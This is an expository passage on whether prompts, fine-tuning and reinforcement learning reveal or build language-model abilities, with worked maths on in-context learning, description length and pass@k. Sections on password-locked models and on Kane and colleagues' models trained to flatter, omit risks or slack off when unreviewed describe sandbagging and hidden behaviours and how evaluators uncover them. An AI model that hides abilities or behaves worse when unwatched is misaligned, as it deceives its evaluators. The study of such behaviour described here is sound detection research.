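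Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich then froze the weights and gave the model Wikipedia text in English, Chinese, Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. They scored its predictions in bits per byte. A score of b bits means that the model typically gave the correct next byte a probability of 2⁻ᵇ, so a model that gives all 256 bytes equal probability scores 8 bits. After a million bytes of context, the score had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language, which means the typical probability of the correct byte had risen from 0.4 per cent to between 19 and 54 per cent. The languages aren't directly comparable, because a character takes one byte in the Latin script but three in Chinese or Hindi.

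The same frozen model also picked up some arithmetic:

- *Counting.* After reading numbers in order, it produced the next number exactly once the count had reached three digits. Steps that required a carry took one digit longer, and carries across several nines took two.
- *Comparing sizes.* After 8,192 examples, it picked the larger of two three-digit numbers 97 per cent of the time when one was half the other, but only 68 per cent of the time when the ratio was 14 to 15.
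- *The digits of π.* It did no better than chance on the binary digits, even after a million of them. A short program can generate these digits, but nothing in the sequence gives the rule away.

This is strong evidence that the context temporarily built an ability. Before it read the Wikipedia text, the model contained no English words or spelling to reveal. It predicted English well only after reading a lot of it, and clearing the context would remove that ability.

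A little information about language did get into the training, though, because Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich chose the settings of their artificial systems by checking how well the training carried over to natural language. Those settings could make the model better at learning languages in general, but there are far too few of them to hold a vocabulary. The model's ability is also limited to prediction. Nobody has shown that it could answer a question in English, and it predicts Wikipedia less well than models trained on trillions of tokens.

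Defenders of the first account could reply that the model is still only picking out a known pattern. Because of the noise, the artificial systems can in principle produce any sequence of bytes, so English has a probability above zero from the start. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich themselves describe their model as approximating the kind of Bayesian inference that Xie and colleagues proposed. But "known" then means only that the pattern has a probability above zero. Choosing one of five equally likely concepts takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits of information. Working out the regularities of English from a family that allows every possible sequence takes vastly more, and all of it has to come from the context, so picking a language out of that family is the same as learning it.

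From the start, the model had a general ability to learn from sequences. This resembles Vygotsky's point that a child can only benefit from help that she is ready to use. Ordinary compression software does a simple version of temporary building. PPMd, a program with no trained weights, predicts each byte from statistics it has collected earlier in the same file, so its record of the file grows while its code stays the same. It compresses source code to 1.82 bits per byte, compared with 1.54 for the frozen model.

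### A context as a change to the weights

There is also a mathematical argument that reading a context amounts to changing the weights. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer combines the current token with information from earlier ones. A feedforward network then processes the result, first multiplying it by a matrix of weights, W.

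Call the vector that reaches W without the context a, and let d be what the context adds to it. With the context, the first step gives

W(a + d) = Wa + Wd

Now remove the context and look for a change M to the weights that gives the same result:

(W + M)a = Wa + Wd, which means that Ma = Wd

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove that the smallest such change is

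M = (Wd)aᵀ / |a|²

Since aᵀa = |a|², multiplying M by a gives Wd. The rest of the feedforward network receives the same numbers as before, so it produces the same output. The formula only requires that a is not zero.

M has rank one, so multiplying any vector by M gives a multiple of Wd. M is also the solution with the smallest sum of squared entries. Every solution has the form M + N, where Na = 0, so every row of N is perpendicular to a. Since every row of M is a multiple of a, the sum of squared entries of M + N is the sum for M plus the sum for N, which is smallest when N is zero.

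A real transformer also adds the attention layer's output directly to the feedforward network's output, so an exact match needs a second correction. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position in a text and every block. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to current designs and tests it on Google's Gemma 3. The researchers prompted the model to give a weather forecast for Mars as a slightly annoyed robot, then removed the prompt and patched the weights instead. With high-precision arithmetic, the patched model chose the same tokens as the original model had with the prompt.

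#### A patch for one query

Let W be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and let a = (1, 0) and d = (0, 1). With the context, the layer's output is a + d = (1, 1). The formula gives a patch M with rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), so W + M has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying W + M by a gives (1, 1), so the patched layer produces the same output without the context.

Now suppose a different query sends the vector (0, 1) to the same patched layer. The layer gives (0, 1), the same result as without the patch, because the patch has no effect on any vector perpendicular to a. If the context also adds d to this second query, the correct result is (0, 2), but the patched layer still gives (0, 1).

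The second query has its own patch, with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). The sum of the two patches works for both queries but fails for a third. For the vector (1, 1), with the same d, it gives (1, 3) instead of the correct (1, 2). In general, each query needs its own patch. Because a model writes one token at a time, Goldwaser and colleagues had to calculate a new patch for every token of the forecast.

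#### What the patch says about building

Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that their result holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network. Such a network produces gibberish with or without a context, yet the formula still gives a patch. It also gives one for the card rules, for the reminder to check each feature, and for an irrelevant paragraph about the weather. So we can't infer from the existence of a patch whether a prompt built an ability, revealed one, or didn't help at all.

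Dherin and colleagues also show that the changes in the patches from one context token to the next have the form of gradient descent, the standard method for training a network. But they point out that any series of additive changes can be written in this form with a suitable choice of quantity to minimise. Goldwaser and colleagues likewise caution that the equivalence does not mean the model runs such a learning procedure.

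The experiments are more informative than the formula here. Dherin and colleagues took a model trained to fit straight-line relationships and compared its patches with real fine-tuning on the same examples. The two reduced the error in similar ways and changed the weights in similar directions. In another small model, they calculated a single patch from up to 100 queries, and it nearly reproduced the context's effect on other queries, so much of what the context contributed in that model was common to many queries. A patch that works across many queries is closer to an ability than one that works once, although making such a gain permanent raises other questions.

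For any single token, the theorem shows that some change to the weights would have had exactly the same effect as the prompt. This removes one argument against temporary building, namely that a prompt cannot build anything because only a change to the weights could. Whether the prompt built an ability still depends on what it supplied and how widely the model can use that, and the theorem does not address either question.

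### Testing for temporary building

The experiments with random and flipped labels suggest a more general test, in which the experimenter keeps the form of the help but changes its content. For the card game, the experimenter could write one prompt in which sevens beat kings and another in which kings beat sevens, then run the frozen model fifty times with each. If the model's moves follow whichever rule it was given, the rule came from the prompt. If it plays the same way with both prompts, the prompt probably did little more than get it to play cards.

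This test shows where the rule came from, but the model could probably follow written rules already. Most temporary building is probably a similar mixture, in which the model applies an old general ability to new material.

*CL-bench* (2026) measures how well models do this with realistic material. Its 1,899 tasks are based on 500 contexts, such as unfamiliar rule systems and procedures, and require knowledge that models could not have picked up in training. When it came out in February, the best model tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent of the tasks.

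The failures don't seem to come from missing information. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5 per cent of the requirements it examined in these tasks to the task or its context, and judged only 0.4 per cent impossible to derive from them. A prompt can therefore contain everything a model needs and still not build the ability, even temporarily. Twelve existing methods for helping models learn from such contexts brought only limited gains over giving them the whole text.

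## How little fine-tuning counts as revealing

Fine-tuning can produce a lasting gain whether it builds a new ability or reveals an existing one, so many researchers try to tell the two apart by how much fine-tuning was needed. If a model does badly at school mathematics and then does well after training on a handful of examples, it presumably knew most of the mathematics already, since so few examples could hardly have taught it.

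The full argument has four steps:

1. The fine-tuning added only a little information to the weights.
2. The skill requires much more information than that.
3. The rest of the information was therefore in the weights before the fine-tuning.
4. A model whose weights hold most of the information that a skill requires already has the skill.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 if both use the same measure of information. Experiments support steps 1 and 2 for some skills. Step 4 is the weak step because a small missing piece can still be essential.

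### Counting bits instead of examples

The number of training examples is a poor measure of how much a model learned, because an example that the model could already predict teaches it almost nothing. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count bits instead. Their measure, *excess description length* or EDL, estimates how much generalizable information a model absorbs from its training examples. An experimenter calculates it like this:

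1. Give the model the first question and note the probability p that it assigns to the correct label. The cost is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit if p is a half and 3 bits if p is an eighth.
2. Update the weights on that example.
3. Do the same for every other example, always noting the cost before the update, and add up the costs.
4. Finish the training, which may take several more passes through the same examples.
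5. Measure the final model's average cost on new questions, called the test loss, and subtract n times this number from the total, where n is the number of training examples.

As a formula, with L for the final test loss and wᵢ₋₁ for the weights just before the update on example i:

EDL = Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, wᵢ₋₁) − n × L

The sum is the length of a message. Suppose Alice wants Bob to have her fine-tuned model, and both of them have the original model and the list of questions. She sends him only the correct labels, in a code that uses few bits for labels to which the current model gives high probability. Alice and Bob each train their copy on every label as it is sent, so the copies stay identical and Bob ends up with the fine-tuned model. That model still can't predict every label perfectly, so Alice would need n × L bits to send the labels for n new questions. Subtracting n × L from the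 sum gives the amount of information that went into the weights.

Here are two invented runs of eight examples each:

| | Cost of each label in bits | Total | Final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 3, then 0.2 seven times | 4.4 | 0.2 | 4.4 − 8 × 0.2 = 2.8 |
| Run B | 3, 3, 2.8, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1, 0.6 | 16.4 | 0.4 | 16.4 − 8 × 0.4 = 13.2 |

Both models initially give the correct label a probability of one in eight, so a test before training would not distinguish them. After training, the typical probability of the correct label is 87 per cent in run A and 76 per cent in run B. The model in run A absorbed 2.8 bits, all from the first example, while the model in run B absorbed nearly five times as much. Run A looks like revealing, which Donoway and colleagues call elicitation, and run B looks like building, which they call teaching.

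A low EDL suggests revealing only when performance has also improved a lot, because EDL is also low when there is nothing to learn. If labels are assigned at random from eight possibilities, encoding each one takes 3 bits during training, and the final model still needs 3 bits for each new one. For eight examples, EDL is then 24 − 24 = 0.

### Why one example can be enough

Donoway and colleagues use simple artificial learners to show what makes EDL values low or high. In one example, the learner has a list of possible rules and must find out which one applies. Say there are eight equally likely rules, and each predicts a different label for the first question. Encoding the correct label takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and learning it rules out the other seven rules. If the remaining rule predicts all later labels with certainty, they add no bits, and EDL is 3 bits. This is nearly what happens in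 run A. Xie and colleagues' models would pick one of five familiar concepts in the same way, except that here the choice changes the weights lastingly.

Donoway and colleagues stress that even a yes-or-no label can remove many bits of uncertainty, which is true if the label is surprising enough. If there are 1,024 equally likely rules and only one predicts "yes", a "yes" takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits to encode and identifies the rule. The two conditions in their formal statement can both hold only if there are as many labels as rules. In that case the label adds exactly as much to EDL as the uncertainty it removes, not less, as the statement suggests it can. So for this kind of learner, a small EDL means that there were few plausible rules left to choose from.

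Other tasks have many parts, and the learner has to meet each of them. Imagine a model learning 100 words of an invented language. Each training example uses one word at random, and an unknown word costs 3 bits more than a known one. With K words, an extra cost of Δ bits and n examples, the expected EDL is about

Δ × [K(1 − e^(−n/K)) − n × e^(−n/K)]

The term K(1 − e^(−n/K)) is the expected number of different words so far, each of which cost Δ extra bits the first time. The share of words that the model still doesn't know is e^(−n/K), and these words keep its test loss up. For the invented language, this gives:

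| Training examples | EDL in bits | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 79 | 0.79 |
| 179 | 160 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.30 |

The first few words hardly help, because most test questions use other words. As the training examples cover more words, each new example contributes more, until most words are familiar and new examples start to repeat old ones. Donoway and colleagues treat an early rise in EDL per example as a sign of building an ability, and a fall from the start as a sign of revealing one.

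Learning the answer format can distort EDL. Suppose the answers in run A had to be full sentences, such as "The answer is 7", and the extra words added 6 bits to the loss on the first example and nothing after that. EDL would rise from 2.8 to 8.8 bits, although the model learned no more about the problems. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer. They also warn that format learning can make EDL per example fall before it rises, a pattern that an experimenter could mistake for revealing. In their simplified calculation, where losses fall in a straight line, EDL per example rises from the start. The beginning of the curve is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter has first accounted for the format.

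### The measure on real models

*Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper, applied EDL to language models on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the relevant knowledge, a single example containing a few bits of information was often enough for it to reach a large part of its best performance. Reaching a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information when the model had to learn the skill.

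Donoway and colleagues describe the set-up of a companion study that appears to be the one discussed here. The models include Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a TinyStories model with 1 billion. When the experimenters shuffled the labels as one control, EDL dropped to nearly zero, so it depends on something learnable in the data and not just on the amount of training.

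In the other, more important control, the experimenters taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, before fine-tuning it on the target task. This cut the information needed for the task by a factor of 10 to 100 and changed the pattern from one typical of building an ability to one typical of revealing it. Because the experimenters had taught the related skill themselves, they knew what the model had learned beforehand, and they could compare it with a copy that had not been taught the skill.

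This is good evidence that prior knowledge lowers EDL, but it doesn't quite show that the model already had the ability. After the lesson in multiplication, the model still needed some training on the new task, and the experiment doesn't determine whether this further training revealed an ability or built a small one.

### Training a handful of parameters

An experimenter can also limit how much fine-tuning changes a model by training very few of its parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) measured how much of the *performance gap* could be closed by training randomly chosen parameters. This gap is the difference between the model's score before fine-tuning and its score after fine-tuning all the weights. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent of it. This held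 across task formats, subject areas, and model sizes and families.

A hundred 16-bit numbers can store at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, which is two or three lines of plain text. This strongly supports step 1, because the limit applies to any training method and any number of examples.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went lower still. By training 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, they raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K from 76 to 91 per cent. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses each trained number to scale a fixed random pattern, then adds the scaled patterns to weight matrices throughout the model, along directions already prominent in them. Training 13 numbers can therefore alter billions of weights, but only in ways that 26 bytes can specify.

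Finding those 208 bits took 90,000 attempts. The training went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem every time. So a change that stores little information can still take a lot of computation to find.

Much of the 15-point improvement on GSM8K may come from how the experimenters posed the questions or marked the answers. In another set of experiments, Morris and colleagues list the same model before fine-tuning at 88.2 per cent on that test, a figure from earlier work. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Across six mathematics tests, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, about two-thirds of the way to the 55.2 per cent reached with full fine-tuning.

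How small the change can be depends on the method and the model:

- *Method.* Morris and colleagues got the 91 per cent with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. When they trained the same 13 numbers to imitate written solutions, accuracy reached only 83 per cent.
- *Model family.* Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models for the same performance, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in its original training.
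- *Model size.* Larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5 per cent of what full fine-tuning achieved.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the weights and that fine-tuning only had to change the style of the answers, for example by making them longer. If so, the 26 bytes have roughly the same effect as an instruction to write out more steps. Fine-tuning would then resemble the teacher's advice to check the features of the row one at a time, except that its effect lasts.

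#### What a model without knowledge can do

Step 2 is the claim that the skill requires much more information than the fine-tuning added. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful control for this. It measures the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with access to a model's weights. The program can contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or trained parameters, so all three kinds of help can be measured in bits.

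A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the accuracy of the 32-billion-weight Olmo3 on GSM8K to 72.2 per cent. Before adaptation, none of the three models in the study scored above 29.6 per cent. Vergara-Browne and colleagues then tried the same methods on the 7-billion-weight Olmo3 and on the same architecture with random weights. The best result was 67.6 per cent with the pre-trained weights and 1.1 per cent with the random ones. The training examples therefore fall far short of producing the skill by themselves, as step 2 requires.

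The control doesn't measure how much information is in the pre-trained weights. To measure that, someone would have to find the shortest program that solves the problems without any model, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult to estimate.

### Having the ingredients and having the skill

These experiments make it very likely that the models already had most of what they needed for school mathematics. Step 4 is the further claim that they therefore had the skill, but this inference does not hold as a general rule.

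Suppose a model can decode messages in a certain cipher when given the key, and an experimenter fine-tunes it until its weights contain a particular 128-bit key. The change takes 16 bytes, fewer than the 26 in the mathematics experiment. The model can now read every message encrypted with that key. It could not do so before, and nothing in its weights would have helped it guess the key. The fine-tuning therefore built this ability, although nearly everything the model uses to read a message was already there.

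The size of the change can also mislead in the other direction. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, looked for behaviours that a model shows only in unusual circumstances. They trained a random fraction of the parameters in an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on blatant examples of a behaviour. Google's Gemma 3 tends to sound distressed after several exchanges with a user, and training 5 per cent of the parameters made it express distress about as strongly as training all of them did. They had to train at least 25 per cent to get it to answer English questions in Greek to a similar degree.

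Gemma can presumably write Greek when asked, so the larger change altered what the model does by default rather than building that ability. The number of parameters an experimenter has to train seems to depend both on whether a model can do something and on how inclined it already is to do it.

#### A fact that the model cannot reach

The content of the change is often more informative than its size. The last section described a test for prompts that keeps the form of the help but alters its content. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, ran a similar test for training, using invented countries and their capitals.

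One model was first trained on a set of capitals written in five formats, and another on the same capitals written only as statements. Both were then trained on new capitals, all written as statements. Both models completed "The capital of X is" correctly almost every time for the new capitals. When the prompt was "- Capital of X:", the first model got 97.7 per cent right and the second got none. Training the second model four times as long on the new statements didn't help.

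The second model had nevertheless learned the facts. When Jang and colleagues added a fixed list of numbers to its internal state just before the answer, its accuracy with the difficult prompt rose from 0 to 92.1 per cent. A list calculated from facts about birth years worked nearly as well for capitals, at 91 per cent, so the list cannot have contained the capitals. This is a very clear case of revealing, even though the list is much longer than 26 bytes.

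Wrong answers during the first round of training also helped. In one version, Jang and colleagues paired every country in that round with another country's capital. The model then learned the new capitals from correct statements and averaged 68 per cent on two unfamiliar prompts, compared with 1 per cent for the model that had only seen statements. The first round taught the model how to respond to a type of request, since wrong capitals can't have supplied the right ones. Min and colleagues' randomly labelled examples similarly showed models what kind of answer to give.

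### Skills that somebody has hidden

In most experiments, nobody knows for certain whether the model had the ability before it received help. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately hiding an ability they know the model has. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) fine-tuned models to use certain skills only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The experimenters then tried to recover the skills without the password.

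A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover a skill completely. Fine-tuning on one skill also brought back others, including some locked behind different passwords. When the experimenters had no demonstrations and could only grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked, but less reliably. That case matters when a model is better than people at a skill, because nobody could then write good demonstrations.

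Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, made a tougher lock using circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal activity that would produce the skill. On multiple-choice questions, suitable prompts recovered the hidden skill from models with either lock, but activation steering, which adds numbers to a model's internal state as it runs, did not. In a programming task, only fine-tuning got past the tougher lock. They conclude that evaluators should fine-tune a model if they can, and their results also suggest that combining methods works better than using one alone.

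Jang and colleagues' list of numbers is also a form of activation steering, and it worked, while Hofstätter and colleagues' steering did not. A method that works for one kind of hidden ability may therefore miss another.

These studies are a good check on whether a method can find an ability that is there, but they don't check whether it would seem to find one that isn't. If an experimenter trains a locked model on ten thousand solved problems, the model may do well because the problems taught it the skill. To rule this out, she needs to give the same training to a second model that never had the skill.

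Kane and colleagues ran this comparison for behaviours. They trained five models to behave badly only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. One model left out obvious risks, for example, and another flattered users by ignoring flaws in their reasoning. Each had a control that never learned the bad behaviour. Ten kinds of manipulative prompt did not distinguish these models from their controls. After further training of 5 per cent of the parameters, every model showed more of its bad behaviour than its control did.

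The comparison worked only within a certain range of trainable parameters. With too few, the models learned nothing, and with too many, the controls caught up. The range also varied with the behaviour. When Kane and colleagues trained all five models on unfinished tasks, as examples of laziness, none learned the behaviour easily with 5 per cent of the parameters, not even the model with hidden laziness. An experimenter who took slow learning as proof that a model had no hidden laziness would have been wrong about that one.

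#### How natural the locks are

A password-locked skill differs from an ordinary latent skill because the model has already performed the whole skill reliably, and still does whenever it is given the password. An ordinary model may be able to do each step of a long calculation without ever having put the steps together. The experimenters also add the lock last, with the same kind of fine-tuning that they later use to remove it, so it makes sense that a little more fine-tuning could undo it.

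Recovering one skill also brought back others, which suggests that the locks had something in common, perhaps a general habit of imitating a weak model. Ordinary latent skills need not share such a habit. So even if a few demonstrations make a password-locked model good at both chemistry and programming, there is little reason to expect the same from a model that nobody has locked.

The tougher lock raises a further problem for the argument from small changes. The amount of fine-tuning needed to unlock the same kind of skill depends on how hard the lock is to undo. An experimenter who measures only the amount of fine-tuning could conclude that the skill is easily accessible in one model and barely present in another, even though both perform equally well with the password.

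Jang and colleagues' capitals are a more natural example, because nobody tried to hide them. The model learned them from ordinary statements but could not use them in a slightly different setting. Training on other formats helped a great deal there, while more of the same training did not help. This suggests that failed fine-tuning may reflect the choice of training examples more than what the model knows.

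### Choosing a cut-off

Whether a change looks small also depends on the training algorithm. If we train the model from run A on the same eight examples with a lower learning rate, so that each update moves the weights less, the examples might take 3, 2.6, 2.2, 1.8, 1.4, 1, 0.6 and 0.2 bits to encode. If the final test loss is still 0.2, EDL is 12.8 − 1.6 = 11.2 bits instead of 2.8. That is close to the EDL of run B, even though the starting model, the examples and the final performance haven't changed.

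Donoway and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and regard it as a feature, because some training procedures extract information more efficiently than others. They recommend using the same algorithm for every comparison, which is sensible for comparing two models or tasks. This works less well for deciding whether a model had an ability before fine-tuning, since the answer shouldn't depend on a later choice of learning rate.

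An experimenter could try to avoid the problem by looking for the smallest change that any known method can find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues do something close to this, but they prove that no procedure can calculate the true minimum in general. Any program that works gives an upper limit, which a better method may later lower. Researchers can therefore show that a small change is enough by finding one, but failing to find one doesn't show that a large change is necessary.

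Even a perfect measure of fine-tuning would not determine how much counts as revealing. The 32-billion-weight Olmo3 scored 72.2 per cent on GSM8K with a program of 4,358 bits, and 78.4 per cent with one of about 1.2 million bits, nearly 300 times as long. It would be odd to say that the longer program revealed the ability to score 72 per cent and built the ability to score 78. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose a single length and score, so they report the whole curve. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* likewise found that performance follows a smooth S-shaped curve as the number of trained parameters increases.

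The pattern in EDL per example doesn't sharply separate revealing from building. Whether an experimenter sees the curve rise before it falls depends on how much the model still has to learn, which is a matter of degree. In the example with the invented language, the peak comes at about 1.8 examples for each missing word. With 100 missing words, that is 179 examples. With two, it is three or four, so an experimenter whose smallest training set has ten examples would see only the fall.

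There seems to be a wide gap between the clearest cases. Donoway and colleagues report that training a small adapter becomes noticeably worse than full fine-tuning once the model absorbs more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter if the model already has the skill, and more than about 1 bit if the skill is new. A cut-off between these values would sort such cases correctly. However, they offer no theoretical reason for the gap, which may exist because they compared skills that were plainly present with skills that were plainly absent.

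Experimenters could look for a natural cut-off between revealing and building by repeating the multiplication experiment in stages. Copies of one checkpoint could get 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 examples of multiplication before training on the target task. If the information needed for the target task dropped suddenly at some number of examples, that number would be a natural cut-off. If it declined gradually, any cut-off would be a choice that the experimenters had to justify by its intended use.

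## Repeated attempts and the dispute over reinforcement learning

A frozen model sometimes solves a problem without a hint or any fine-tuning, because someone has run it several hundred times. A checkpoint can give 256 fresh answers to the same row, which the girl with the shapes could never do. If one of the 256 is right, that may suggest the model had a latent ability. Researchers have used this inference in a long dispute over whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct answers, reveals abilities or builds them.

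They measure success over repeated attempts with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92 per cent, but for a problem with a 0.01 per cent chance it is only about 2.5 per cent. First attempts alone would hardly reveal the difference, because the model nearly always fails both problems.

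An experimenter has to estimate pass@k from n attempts, of which c are correct. Using c/n for p in the formula gives too low a result on average. The standard unbiased estimator, which Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, writes out, is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. With one success in ten attempts and k = 5, the estimate is 1 − 126/252 = 0.5, while the simple formula gives 0.41. The estimator needs at least k attempts per problem. A model's score on a test is the average of the estimates for all the test's problems.

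### One success in hundreds of attempts

A correct final answer can be a lucky guess. In the AIME, an American mathematics competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone who made 256 random guesses at each problem would hit the right number on about 23 per cent of the problems. Luck is a much less plausible explanation for a program that passes a demanding set of tests, or for a page of valid reasoning.

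Yue, Chen and colleagues therefore read some of the reasoning themselves in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They checked school mathematics problems from GSM8K that a *base model*, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, solved in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts. At least one attempt contained correct reasoning on 24 of 25 of these problems, and on five of six AIME problems, excluding one unclear case. These rare successes were mostly real solutions, although Yue and colleagues accept that if k, the number of attempts, were astronomically large, even random tokens would produce one.

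A single success gives only a rough estimate of p, the model's chance of success on each attempt. One success in 256 attempts gives a 95 per cent interval for p of about 0.07 to 2.2 per cent. If p is exactly 1 in 256, there is a 37 per cent chance that another 256 attempts will all fail. An experimenter could therefore call a problem solvable after one set of attempts and unsolvable after the next, even though the weights are the same.

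### A pool of copies and its checker

Running 256 copies of a checkpoint at once saves time but gives the same chance of success as starting 256 fresh conversations with one copy. The copies are much more useful when something can pick out a correct attempt, such as a set of tests for a program. With a perfect checker, 299 copies are enough to solve a problem 95 per cent of the time if each has a 1 per cent chance of success. If each has a 0.01 per cent chance, it takes almost 30,000 copies.

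Without a checker, the copies could vote. But if 1 per cent of them give the right answer and 30 per cent agree on the same wrong one, a vote will nearly always pick the wrong answer, and adding copies makes this more certain. An imperfect checker is also risky. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 1 per cent of the wrong ones. If p is 1 per cent, the first answer it accepts is right only about half the time:

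0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.50

If p is 0.01 per cent, the accepted answer is right about one time in a hundred.

The ability to solve such a problem *dependably* therefore belongs to the pool and its checker together. Without the checker, the user has 256 answers and doesn't know which to trust. But the model still produces the solution itself. Picking one attempt out of 256 supplies at most log₂ 256 = 8 bits of information, far less than a page of proof contains. An AIME answer takes only 10 bits to specify, however, so the checker contributes a much larger share, up to 8 of those bits, when only the final number counts.

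### The case for sharpening

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model attempts each training problem several times, often eight, and a program checks the answers. The training algorithm then makes the correct attempts more probable and the incorrect ones less probable. A popular algorithm called GRPO decides how strongly to reinforce each attempt by calculating

(reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

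where the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the problem contributes nothing. With p at 1 per cent, this happens 92 per cent of the time.

Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same weights, so the model can lose a rare solution before the algorithm ever reinforces it. An invented test with two problems shows what this does to the scores:

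| | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After training | 80% | 0.01% | 40% | 51% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva problems, a 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. On the AIME, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved.

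They concluded that reinforcement learning *sharpens* the model, making solutions it could already produce more likely without adding new ones. On this account, it reveals an ability the model already had. By contrast, *distillation*, which is fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model, raised pass@k at every k they tested.

*The Invisible Leash* (2025) also concludes that current training mostly preserves the range of problems a base model can solve instead of expanding it. *What Broke & Why* (2026) also reports that training raised the pass@1 of a 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent.

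An early objection was that pass@k gives credit for right answers reached by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, and found gains from training at every k. This result is hard to reconcile with the valid reasoning that Yue and colleagues found behind most of the rare successes, but they read solutions to only a few dozen problems.

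### Whether the curves really cross

Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, asked whether the base models' lead at large k was more than noise. Yang tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had analysed, and counted a crossover only if there was clear evidence that training helped at some k and hurt at a larger one. Only one model met this standard, by a narrow margin, and none did after Yang corrected for the number of comparisons.

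The limit on answer length also matters, because an answer that runs out of space counts as wrong. On the same 1,000 problems, DeepScaleR-1.5B stayed ahead of its base model with a limit of 8,000 tokens. It fell behind at large k with a limit of 16,000, but the gap was statistically clear only at 32,000. At 8,000 tokens, 31 per cent of the base model's answers ran out of space, compared with 12 per cent of the trained model's.

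The crossing is real in some models, but it isn't general. With the longest limit and 1,060 new problems, two trained models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their base model. Two with 7 billion weights did not, at least up to k = 128. Yang also trained a small Qwen model in several ways and tested each version with up to 4,096 attempts on 3,000 problems. All four versions trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on written solutions, kept the model ahead throughout.

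The losses are also less uniform than "sharpening" suggests. One base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, it solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all. Hard problems got easier on average, but the loss at large k came from the 2 to 3 per cent of problems that the base model could solve and on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Even when Yang gave the trained model up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue, it still failed most of these problems.

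Zhou traces the losses to problems that the base model solves in roughly 0.2 to 10 per cent of attempts. Standard training lowered pass@256 on these problems by 39 points. The size of the loss is doubtful, because Zhou lists 654 lost problems in this group but only about 200 across all groups. Zhou also tested a modified version of the training, which applied only a penalty for drifting away from the base model on problems where the base model had failed all eight attempts. This raised pass@256 on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, to 73.0 per cent, compared with 69.1 for the base model and 68.3 after standard training. Reinforcement learning therefore does not have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

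### Problems the base model never solved

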